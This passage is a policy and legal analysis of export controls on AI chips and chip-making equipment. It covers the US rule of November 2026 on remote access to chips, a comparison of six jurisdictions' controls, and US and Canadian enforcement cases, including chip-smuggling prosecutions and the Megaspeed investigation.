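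The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026), published on 23 October, proposes further changes to controls on chip-making equipment and advanced computing. The department expected them to take effect in early December, subject to approval by ministers and Parliament. The notice gives no thresholds, so it does not show whether the limit for AI chips will change.

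### The US exception for countries with equivalent controls

On 6 September 2024 BIS began requiring licences worldwide for certain quantum computers, cryogenic chips, gate-all-around technology and related equipment. At the same time it created License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC), which removes the need for a licence if the destination has equivalent controls. *Commerce Department Adopts Sweeping Changes in U.S. Export Controls* (Ward, Townsend and Lo, 2024) calls it an entirely new type of exception.

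A company in Colorado could send a controlled cryogenic chip to a laboratory in Germany under licence exception IEC, without applying for a licence, if a BIS chart shows that Germany qualifies for that item. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Controls on Additive Manufacturing, Quantum Computing, and Advanced Semiconductor* explains that the exception also covers re-exports among eligible countries and transfers within them. The German laboratory could later pass the chip to an eligible French one, although it might still need permission under European rules.

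ArentFox Schiff's *Qualms About Quantum* describes the first eligible countries as close Western European allies, Australia and Japan. It does not mention Canada, which had listed much of the same technology two months earlier.

A country qualifies for the exception by changing its export law; being an ally is not enough. This benefits the United States because a German laboratory that receives a chip needs its own government's permission to send it on to China. If an ally had no equivalent controls, US officials would have to police that sale alone.

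BIS also reduced the disruption for countries that had not yet qualified. A general licence let companies keep sending gate-all-around technology to users in Country Groups A:5 and A:6, which include South Korea and Taiwan, for work that had begun by 6 September 2024, but they had to report to BIS each year. Foreign employees who already had access to newly controlled technology could generally keep it without a licence.

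License Exception IEC applies only to items that BIS newly controlled in September 2024, so it does not cover AI chips in 3A090. A country that lists chips at 6,000 does not gain easier access to H100s through it.

### Six jurisdictions compared

In this table, "use controls" means rules for goods that are not on a list. The Canadian entries on AI chips and newer equipment reflect the April 2026 proposal.

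| | AI chips listed | Chip-making equipment listed | Use controls | Foreign-made goods | Rented computing | Destinations exempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Proposed at TPP 6,000 | Etching and masks; lithography and deposition proposed | Weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems | Mainly goods leaving Canada | No specific rule | United States |
| United States | TPP 4,800, or lower for dense chips | Broad list | Weapons, military users, supercomputers, chip factories | De minimis and foreign direct product rules | Rule of November 2026 | For AI chips, most allies, unless the buyer's parent is in Macau or a D:5 country |
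| European Union | TPP 6,000 | Broad list, extended in November 2026 | Weapons of mass destruction, military use in embargoed countries, cyber-surveillance | Goods leaving or crossing the EU; some sales by EU brokers | No specific rule known | Trade within the EU; general authorisation for nine partners |
| United Kingdom | TPP 6,000 | Similar to the 2025 EU list; update proposed | Weapons of mass destruction, military use in embargoed countries and China, sanctions evasion | Goods leaving or crossing the UK; some brokered sales | No specific rule known | Open licence for approved partners |
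| Japan | Not on the 2023 list; later position unclear | 23 types added in 2023 | Weapons of mass destruction and some conventional weapons | Mainly goods leaving Japan; some brokered sales | No specific rule known | None, but simpler licensing for 42 countries and regions |
| Netherlands | TPP 6,000, through the EU list | EU list and national rules | As in the EU | As in the EU | No specific rule known | As in the EU for items on the EU list |

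The equipment lists have converged most. The chip thresholds are close, but only the US entry covers the A100 or includes a performance-density test.

Canada's control of unlisted goods is the narrowest in the table. For example, the UK can require a licence for an ordinary processor going to a military user in China, a sale that Canada's item 5505 would not normally cover. The UK added another power in May 2026. According to Brohi's *Goods exporters face stringent requirements under new compliance measures*, this power lets the government require a licence for particular exports under its sanctions rules.

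Canada is also stricter on exports to its allies. The EU's general authorisation covers many listed goods for nine partners, including Canada, Japan, the UK and the United States. In June 2026 the UK added South Korea, Singapore, Chile and Uruguay to its open licence, a change expected to save more than 500 individual applications a year, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The UK's new consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence*. If these permissions cover the new chip entries, a Munich company could send H100s to Toronto without an individual licence. A Toronto company would need an individual permit to send them to Munich under the Canadian proposal.

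The table does not show how officials decide applications. The United States publishes review standards for particular countries, and it presumes denial for many chip sales to China. The EU list requires a licence to send an H100 to Shanghai but contains no instruction to refuse one. Each member state decides its own applications. It must consult any other member state that has refused an essentially identical sale in recent years, but it can still approve the sale. Canada, the UK and Japan also decide case by case and have no published presumption of denial for chips going to China.

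### Respect for jurisdiction or an opening for diversion

The gap in reach may exist because these governments respect each other's authority. If Germany and Canada control the same machine, each can decide on exports from its own territory, and neither needs to regulate the other's companies. The European Community made a similar case against US pipeline controls in 1982. The US partly accepts this approach, since BIS exempted Canada and 32 other countries from the licence requirement in its 2024 equipment product rule. The Dutch also took over licensing of ASML's older immersion machines by adopting their own export control.

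The gap also makes diversion easier. A German dealer could get a licence to sell H100s to a Malaysian company that then resells them to China. The dealer may have broken German law if it lied about the buyer, but German export law, unlike US law, does not normally require the Malaysian company to get permission for the resale. A European or Japanese toolmaker could similarly supply China from a plant in a third country, although its home government might still control the technology it sent to that plant.

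Differences in refusal policy have a similar effect, because a buyer that one government turns down can try another. Wassenaar members notify each other of some refusals for items on the common lists, but the new national entries are not on those lists. Allied officials would have to share refusals for these items in other ways, and they cannot be sure that another government will also refuse.

The jurisdictional argument is stronger for equipment than for chips. Only a few companies make the most advanced machines, which are large and need regular servicing, so the manufacturer's government has a good chance of learning where they go. Thousands of dealers and data centres can resell AI chips, and a valuable shipment fits in a few crates. If allied governments adopt matching control lists for chips but do not control resale, they depend on the first buyer's honesty and on US enforcement abroad.

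## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy H100s could usually rent them. Since 2023 exporters had needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world, but the company could pay a data centre in Malaysia to run its programs on the same chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips, much higher than the size of their economies would suggest. Smugglers probably took some of those chips on to China, but companies had less reason to smuggle while renting appeared to be legal.

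Renting out remote access to chips appeared legal because BIS had said it was. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that a company renting out computing power "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

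Members of Congress tried to change this with the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given BIS explicit power over foreign adversaries' use of American technology through cloud services. BIS supported the bill. The House passed it in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued its own rule that November.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS considers public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. BIS said in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. The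 text refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", following an executive order.

### The limit of 12 million TPP

The main change is section 744.24 of the EAR, a new end-use control. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to or for companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. The control also covers servers that contain the chips and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. BIS reviews applications case by case and allows no licence exceptions. It can also tell individual suppliers that they need a licence.

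An H100 has a TPP of 15,832. A data centre could therefore give Chinese companies access to 757 of them, with a combined TPP of 11,984,824, and stay below the limit. One more would bring the total to 12,000,656. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a rounder figure of about 750 from the technology site TechCrunch. With newer chips, a data centre reaches the limit much sooner:

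| Nvidia chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the limit | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 301 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 334 | about 42 |

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and points out that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies ship more than twice that amount as a small order. The comparison is loose, because the older limit applied to what one buyer could import in a year and the new one applies to what Chinese customers can use. But 12 million TPP is small for AI training. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 had a combined TPP of about 32 million.

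The limit applies to the computing power available at one time, not to the total computation used. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, so 757 H100s could do the same training in roughly five months. A model that needed ten times as much computation would take more than four years. Developers who stay below the limit can still train modest models, but they would fall far behind on the largest ones.

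It is unclear whether BIS will add up the access of separate Chinese customers. WilmerHale describes counting the access of covered companies together, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a limit for a single company. BIS uses both the singular and the plural in the preamble. Three unrelated Chinese companies that each rented 300 H100s from the same data centre would exceed the limit together but not separately. The word "aggregate" in the rule favours the stricter reading, and a cautious operator would probably follow it.

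### Linked data centres and indirect customers

BIS also adds up computing power across linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid the limit simply by dividing the chips between buildings. Linked data centres are separate sites, connected physically or digitally, that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. A Chinese company that rents 400 H100s in Kuala Lumpur and 400 in Tokyo from the same operator has about 12.7 million TPP if the sites are linked and about 6.3 million at each if they are not.

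Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. This could be a sensible way to comply, but a developer could also use it to get around the rule by training a different model at each unlinked site and staying within the limit at all of them. Training a single large model across those sites would be much harder, because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

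The rule also covers access through an intermediary. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS says in the preamble that a licence may be needed when a customer from another country trains AI models for a D:5 company, helps train them or provides models to it. If a start-up in Singapore rented 1,000 H100s in Japan and trained a model for a company in Beijing, someone in the chain would need a licence.

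Providing models is the broadest of these categories. Read literally, it could cover a French developer that trains a general-purpose model for the world market and has one Chinese customer. BIS may not have meant to cover such a developer, and it could say so in response to comments.

### What suppliers and data centres have to check

The licence requirement depends on the supplier's "knowledge". To show that it lacks knowledge, a supplier has to find out how the data centre screens its customers and keep records of the answers. It must ask whether people or companies in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control any of those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, that is a red flag, and BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless it resolves the red flag before shipping.

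Holland & Knight notes that the questions about control seem to go further than the ultimate-parent test. For example, a cloud customer based in Singapore with no Chinese parent company might have a Chinese founder who controls most of the votes. This customer could alarm a supplier even if the licence requirement did not apply to it.

Suppliers that ship chips without a licence must tell the recipient that it will need one if it later provides Chinese companies with computing power above the limit. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the company using or transferring the chips for that purpose must then apply. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, even if the servers stay where they are. The requirement applies to any company that holds the chips, even if it didn't help import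 them. WilmerHale finds no exception for data centres that American companies run abroad.

Building US chips into foreign servers does not avoid the restrictions either. Companies cannot rely on the de minimis rule if they know at any point in the chain that the data centre will use the finished product for a prohibited purpose.

### Recommender systems

The main exclusion is for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products, services or content, such as shoes in an online shop or the next video on social media. BIS considers these systems less of a security threat. Chinese internet companies with foreign users have a strong need for them, so the exclusion could preserve a good deal of legitimate business.

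To qualify, a system must be used only for recommendations and must not generate text, images, audio, video or software. The system an app uses to select videos, for example, could qualify. The data centre must also provide the computing power exclusively for recommender systems, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS.

This condition will be hard to check because the same H100s can rank videos in the morning and train a language model in the afternoon, and nothing in the hardware prevents the change. BIS can later compare the report with what the customer did, but only if someone inspects the data centre's records.

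### Existing services and earlier shipments

Data centres that were already providing a significant volume of computing power to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", in the words of the rule.

BIS does not define "significant" for this purpose. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), it is reasonable to expect the 12 million TPP threshold to apply. WilmerHale raises the more basic problem that BIS does not say which prohibition the licence would lift. If the chips arrived lawfully and their use has not changed, it is not obvious that there is any new export or transfer to license. The threat of losing future chips may persuade operators to apply anyway.

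BIS allows shipments that were on their way on 19 November to continue under the old rules if they arrive within 30 days.

### The claim about "for an entity"

BIS also announced an interpretation of an older rule that could affect some companies more than the new rule. Since 2023, section 744.23 has required a licence for AI chips sent anywhere in the world "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Many companies took the "entity" to be the company that received the chips. BIS now says the phrase has always covered shipments on behalf of such an entity, including when it bought the chips indirectly or was the exclusive or primary remote user. A primary user is one with more than half of the data centre's total computing power.

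The two tests produce different results because one depends on the customer's share of the data centre and the other on how much computing power the customer can use. The next table shows the results of both tests for a single Chinese customer renting H100s outside China.

| H100s in the data centre | H100s the customer rents | Share | TPP rented | Section 744.23, as BIS reads it | Section 744.24 |
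|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 per cent | 1.6 million | Licence required | Below the limit |
| 1,000 | 800 | 80 per cent | 12.7 million | Licence required | Licence required |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5 per cent | 7.9 million | Not covered | Below the limit |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 per cent | 15.8 million | Not covered | Licence required |

The first row shows that a small data centre serving only one Chinese company does not benefit from the new limit. It may also face a harder review, because BIS generally presumes denial for chips covered by the older rule but reviews applications under the new one case by case. A Chinese company would therefore have a better chance of approval as a minority customer in a large data centre than as the only customer in a small one.

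BIS advises companies that broke the older rule under its new reading to submit a voluntary self-disclosure. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable, and the National Law Review objects that BIS is treating the ban as retroactive. The history supports these objections, since BIS did not mention rented computing power when it adopted the phrase, and in the same 2023 rule it asked the cloud industry how to address remote access. BIS later supported a bill to give it power over remote access.

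BIS has some basis for its position. The old advisory opinions concerned providing computing power as a service, while section 744.23 concerns the shipment of chips. If a Chinese company arranged for a dealer to fill a Malaysian data centre with chips that only the company would use, it is natural to say the shipment was for that company. The argument is much weaker for an ordinary cloud provider that bought chips for general use and later rented 51 per cent of them to a Chinese customer.

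Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* describes guidance from June 2026. BIS told exporters to keep applying for licences when chips were for companies based in a D:5 country, but said that bona fide data-centre operators could keep using the chips they already had, provided that they otherwise complied with the EAR.

### Five countries and the United Arab Emirates

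The second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The requirement applies even to a single chip, whatever the buyer plans to use it for. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies it on the grounds that buyers there are more likely than normal to divert chips. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser.

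BIS reviews these applications case by case, which puts Singapore in a worse position than Vietnam or Saudi Arabia, for which BIS presumes approval. National Law Review (2026) lists the effectiveness of the country's own export controls and its cooperation with BIS among the factors, so governments can improve their companies' chances by tightening their controls. Malaysia had already moved in that direction the week before the rule appeared, when its trade minister announced that data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

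This part does not require a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. The supplier must file a report by the first business day of the following month, listing the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. An American cloud company can therefore build a data centre in Malaysia without applying for each shipment, while a Malaysian competitor cannot. Both must still comply with the limit on Chinese customers.

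BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. It could add companies involved in the evasion to the Entity List. These threats put diplomatic pressure on countries beyond the five that the rule names.

Law firms disagree about how the rule treats the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight lists a new licence requirement for the country, with an exception for transactions that involve only certain preapproved companies. A&O Shearman links the provision to a separate rule of July 2026 that gave the Emirates more favourable treatment. It says that a licence is required only to the extent that the July rule already required one, and that BIS presumes approval. Several other firms do not list the Emirates among the new destinations.

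The second explanation fits the history better, because the 2023 rule already required licences for the Emirates. Both explanations lead to similar advice, which is that preapproved companies can avoid applying for licences and others should check the July rule before shipping.

### Foundries and chip designers

The third part concerns who designs a chip. Under the foundry rule of January 2025, BIS presumes that most advanced logic chips are controlled AI chips, but manufacturers could overcome the presumption by confirming that a finished chip had few enough transistors. BIS has now removed that option for chips from many designers, including any designer located in, or with an ultimate parent based in, Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5 or one of the five newly covered countries.

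Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur designs a car chip with 10 billion transistors, and TSMC makes and packages it in Taiwan. Before November 2026, TSMC could confirm the transistor count and treat the chip as an ordinary product. Now the designer generally has to be approved or authorised, however small the chip. Companies have to apply to join the list of approved designers, according to an April notice (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

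A related addition to section 744.23 requires a licence for any destination when a manufacturer ships a covered chip for a designer that is neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight warns that this will immediately disrupt designers based outside Taiwan and the countries in groups A:1 and A:5, because they cannot become authorised. The most important example is Israel, which has a large chip-design industry and close ties to the United States, but whose companies will need individual approval. Canada is in both groups, so Canadian designers can still qualify as authorised.

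BIS wants more oversight of companies from certain countries that order advanced chips from manufacturers elsewhere. One danger is that a designer orders chips on behalf of another company, as the Chinese designer Sophgo reportedly did for Huawei. Rules based on transistor counts made this difficult but relied on manufacturers to verify the counts. BIS can investigate the designer itself before approving it, but harmless companies will have to wait for approval.

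### What BIS rescinded

The rule formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced. It removes the worldwide licence requirement and country groups, the two licence exceptions for favoured countries and small orders, and the programme for approved data-centre operators. It keeps a licence exception for manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. A chip made in Taiwan therefore remains subject to the EAR after a company builds it into a foreign server.

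BIS also removed the control on model weights (ECCN 4E091) and the product rule that extended it abroad. The government can still restrict particular models, as it did in June 2026 when it required a licence to export two Anthropic models.

BIS now concentrates on what Chinese companies can use instead of limiting how many chips a country can buy, as the Diffusion Rule did. India and Poland will face no national limit, and a data centre in either country can grow to any size if its operator keeps its Chinese customers below the threshold.

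### Objections to the rule

Most of the published criticism so far comes from law firms that advise affected companies. The positions of the Chinese government, Nvidia and the five newly covered countries were still unclear in early December.

WilmerHale questions whether BIS has legal authority for every part of the rule. The Export Control Reform Act covers exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology, and BIS had long said that renting out a computer was none of these. BIS also asked Congress for this power, which suggests that it did not already have it. BIS replies that the rule is a "logical extension" of the existing licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies.

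That reply is strongest for new shipments. BIS often requires a licence because of what the recipient will do with an item, and a data centre's choice of customers is part of what it does with its chips. Under the EAR, a change of end use within a country also counts as a transfer, which supports the requirement for chips whose use changes later. The reply is weakest for existing services where neither the user nor the use has changed. A company that challenged this part of the rule would risk its supply of American chips.

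The customer checks also raise concerns. Suppliers need information from data centres, which need it from customers, some of whom have customers of their own. Contracts or privacy laws may prevent data centres and customers from sharing it. But a rule that required checking only the name on the rental contract would be easy to avoid, because a Chinese company could rent through a subsidiary or a friendly start-up. Data centres are also better placed than anyone else to know who uses their machines. The burden of these checks seems more justified for a customer renting hundreds of chips than for one renting a few.

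The rule may also be inconsistent with how BIS treats sales to China itself. BIS licensed 150,000 H200s for Tencent, nearly 200 times the number that would exceed the limit if Tencent rented them abroad. If the danger is that Chinese companies will train models with military uses, those chips should be at least as worrying in China as abroad. BIS can answer that direct sales require a licence application, with conditions on use and volume, while foreign data centres could rent out the same chips without telling anyone. The new rule lets officials review both. This defence works only if they use similar standards for both, and the EAR do not explain how they will decide applications for rented computing power.

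### Data centres in Canada

Katten assures data centres in allied countries that the rule does not ban US chips. A Canadian-owned data centre can still buy H100s without a US licence if it has no covered customers above the limit. But it will have to answer its suppliers' questions about its customers, and the suppliers will probably write the answers into their contracts.

The operator has to count a Toronto subsidiary of a Shenzhen company as Chinese, even if all its staff are in Canada. A Canadian university or AI company does not normally count as Chinese, but the operator has to look more closely if that customer is training a model for a Chinese partner. If Chinese customers use more than 12 million TPP, the operator needs a US licence. An operator that was already serving them at that level on 19 November has until 17 February 2027 to get one. Section 744.23 is a separate issue if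 a single Chinese customer has more than half of the computing power, at any volume.

Canadian law does not require a permit for the same service, because the chips never leave the country. Canadian operators therefore have to collect customer information that the US government requires but Canada's export controls do not.

Canadian companies may also lose business to American competitors. The rule governs chips that have left the United States, so it does not apply to chips in a Texas data centre. A Chinese company could rent 1,000 H100s there without triggering section 744.24, although other US controls would still prohibit helping it with weapons or military intelligence work. A Canadian company selling the same service would need a US licence. BIS may prefer to have such customers use data centres in the United States, where US authorities can demand records more easily.

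## Enforcement in the two countries

US authorities can fine a Canadian data centre that breaks the US rule on rented computing power, even if it has broken no Canadian law. Since 2025 they have obtained nearly $400 million in penalties from two suppliers to the chip industry and have charged 14 people in five cases involving Nvidia equipment. The best-known Canadian prosecutions concern other goods, partly because Canada's export control list still hardly covers AI chips.

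### Agencies and penalties

BIS has its own criminal investigators. They work with the FBI and with Homeland Security Investigations, which handles smuggling cases. BIS can impose civil fines itself, but only the Justice Department can prosecute.

The Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA) and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) enforce Canadian export controls, according to the Canada Gazette. The CBSA checks permits at the border and detains shipments that lack them, while the RCMP investigates suspected crimes. Global Affairs Canada can suspend or cancel a permit.

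| Maximum penalty | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Prison for exporting without permission | 20 years | 10 years |
| Criminal fine | $1 million per violation, or more under other laws | C$250,000 for a less serious (summary) offence; no fixed limit for an indictable one |
| Civil or administrative fine | About $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | None under the EIPA; C$25,000 per contravention of customs law |
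| Loss of trading rights | Order barring a company from trading in goods subject to the EAR | Refusal, suspension or cancellation of permits |

The largest practical difference is the US civil fine, which rises with the value of the goods and does not require BIS to prove that a company meant to break the law. If a company carelessly exported $10 million of listed equipment, BIS could fine it up to $20 million without a criminal trial. Canadian officials would have to either prosecute the company or impose a customs penalty too small to affect it much.

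US prosecutors have to prove a wilful violation, but they can add other charges, such as smuggling, which carries up to ten years in prison. A court can also fine a company twice what it gained from the offence.

Both governments encourage companies to report their own violations. When a company does so, BIS starts from a lower penalty, which even in a serious case is no more than half the legal maximum. The Justice Department generally declines to prosecute a company that promptly reports a possible crime, cooperates and fixes the problem, unless there are aggravating factors. Global Affairs Canada can offer less for disclosing because it has no civil fine to reduce.

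BIS also checks on foreign buyers in person, before it issues a licence or after the goods arrive. If a foreign government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can start restricting the buyer and can later move it to the Entity List. BIS has only about a dozen officers posted abroad for this work.

Congress gave BIS about $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, up from $191 million. That money has to cover licensing and rule-writing as well as enforcement. Employees have been leaving BIS steadily since the start of 2025, according to The Wire China, so the extra money may not quickly produce more investigations. Canadian spending is hard to compare because the CBSA and the RCMP enforce export controls alongside many other laws. The Canadian government did not expect its April 2026 proposal to require new resources.

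### Cadence, Applied Materials and TSMC

Cadence Design Systems, a California company that makes chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty to conspiracy and pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties. Between 2015 and 2021 it had sold about $45 million of design tools to a front for China's National University of Defense Technology, the military university that developed the TianHe supercomputers. Some employees knew who the customer was and hid this from the company's compliance staff.

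In February 2026 Applied Materials, the largest US maker of chip-making equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million in a civil settlement for sending ion implanters to SMIC, a Chinese foundry on the Entity List. Ion implanters fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. The company first sent the machines to its South Korean subsidiary for assembly, but they remained subject to US export controls. BIS valued the 56 shipments, made in 2021 and 2022, at about $126 million, so the fine was twice their value, the legal maximum.

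Neither case involved AI chips. The penalties were large enough to give other suppliers a reason to check their customers, but came years after the buyers received the goods.

The inquiry into TSMC could lead to a larger penalty. Reuters reported in April 2025 that the company might have to pay $1 billion or more. The inquiry concerns TSMC silicon that TechInsights found in a Huawei AI processor in 2024. CSIS later estimated that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies, apparently without knowing they were for Huawei. If that is right, TSMC supplied Huawei with far more processors than the smuggling cases below involved in total. It is unclear whether the inquiry has ended.

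### The smuggling prosecutions of 2025 and 2026

The table shows the status of the main US cases in early December 2026. The sums are not comparable because some measure orders and others measure payments or goods delivered.

| Case and defendants | Sum named | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Houston: Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global | $160 million of chips exported or ordered for export | Guilty pleas, October 2025; sentence unclear |
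| Houston: Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong | Part of the same network | Not-guilty pleas; no known verdict |
| Tampa: four people linked to Janford Realtor | $3.89 million in payments from China | Charges, November 2025; outcomes unclear |
| New York: Ting-Wei Sun | $510 million of servers diverted | Guilty plea, late 2026; sentencing due September 2027 |
| New York: Yih-Shyan Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang | The same servers | Liaw pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027; Chang is at large |
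| Los Angeles: Greg Lui | $300 million of servers | Arrest and charges, October 2026 |

*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) adds these four sums to get about $974 million. That total includes both admitted and alleged conduct, and both completed and attempted sales.

The Houston case is the best documented because Hsu admitted his part. KEDT (2025) reports that the US attorney there called his conviction the first for diverting AI chips. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They used false paperwork, and more than $50 million came from China to pay for the chips.

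Most of the $160 million may never have reached China. Hsu's company paid its supplier only about $53 million, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. According to The Wire China's account of the plea agreement, a first order of 60 circuit boards, worth $10.8 million, went through Singapore to Hong Kong. BIS agents stopped part of a second order, for 2,400 chips, in Atlanta in February 2025. They removed more chips from a New Jersey warehouse that May after a tip. The network, which thought thieves had taken the goods, paid $1 million into an account the government controlled.

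The New York case involves servers from Super Micro Computer, a California manufacturer that is not a defendant. Prosecutors say a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and sent many on to China. The $510 million covers only servers allegedly diverted between late April and mid-May 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. Liaw co-founded Super Micro, Chang managed its business in Taiwan, and Sun was a contractor. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists Sun's four counts, which include obstruction of justice and conspiracy to violate export controls.

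The indictment's obstruction charge alleges that Sun helped fill a warehouse with non-working machines so that an inspecting Commerce Department officer would believe the real servers were still there. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Super Micro's own compliance team had recorded 2,107 servers in an audit a few months earlier. Prosecutors say those were also dummies, so if the allegations are true, counting the machines failed to reveal the substitution both times.

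Lui owned a computer company near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) quotes an FBI official as saying that Lui allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. The servers went first to Malaysia and Singapore, and shipments there did not then require a US licence, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. Since November 2026, sales to most buyers there have required one, so BIS can now question such a sale in advance, though a smuggler can still lie in the application.

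Accounts of the Tampa case differ on what reached China. Dennis says that the group exported 400 A100s and that agents stopped a shipment of 50 H200s. Maruccia (2025) reports in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* that the H200s reached China.

Prison sentences may be much shorter than the maximum. In June 2026, a California court sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). One case doesn't establish a pattern, and Hsu and Sun pleaded guilty to schemes involving much larger sums. But a term that short may not deter someone who expects to make millions.

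Other governments have begun to prosecute too. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. The prosecutors say 74 of the servers entered China.

### The Canadian connection in Houston

Yuan is a Canadian citizen who lives in Mississauga, Ontario, and runs the US subsidiary of a Beijing IT company. FBI agents arrested him in Virginia in November 2025. Prosecutors accuse him of organising the inspection of the detained chips for the Chinese buyer's side and of helping to invent a story to get them released. He faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine if convicted.

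The case also includes an allegation that AI chips moved through Canada, which the Canadian government's analysis of its April 2026 proposal does not mention. Humphreys (2025) reports in *Canadian accused of illegal US$30M plot to export Nvidia's high-tech AI chips* that US authorities seized about $30 million of goods addressed to an air freight facility in Mississauga. Warehouse workers told agents that they had recently sent several similar shipments to Canada. Investigators found five batches of chips that the network had disguised as ordinary computer parts and exported to Canada, probably on their way to China.

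The route through Canada makes sense because an American company does not need a licence to send an AI chip to a Canadian user, so a shipment to Toronto attracts less attention than one to Hong Kong. US law still treated the goods as an export to China. Canadian law offered less protection, because the chips probably fell outside item 5400 and no other entry specifically covered AI chips. The false description could still have been a customs offence.

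If Canada adopted its April 2026 proposal, sending those H100s on from Toronto would generally require a permit. The CBSA would still have to detect that a box labelled "adapters" contained chips. In the Houston case, a tip led investigators to the New Jersey warehouse.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that began as the offshore unit of a Chinese gaming firm. It committed to buy about $2 billion of Nvidia chips, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, which draws on a New York Times investigation. US officials suspect it diverted chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls, and it has hired a US law firm to count its chips, according to dpa-AFX's *Nvidia-Affäre* (2026).

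The Commerce and Justice departments confirmed the investigation on 16 November 2026. An AFP report, Khaleej Times' *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026), gives their timeline:

- The Commerce Department began to investigate in 2024.
- In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and US agents inspected its site in Singapore. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

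On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Supplying them with anything subject to the EAR now requires a licence, and applications face a presumption of denial. In the rule, BIS cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. Alibaba, which owns one of the seven, called that company's listing a mistake, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

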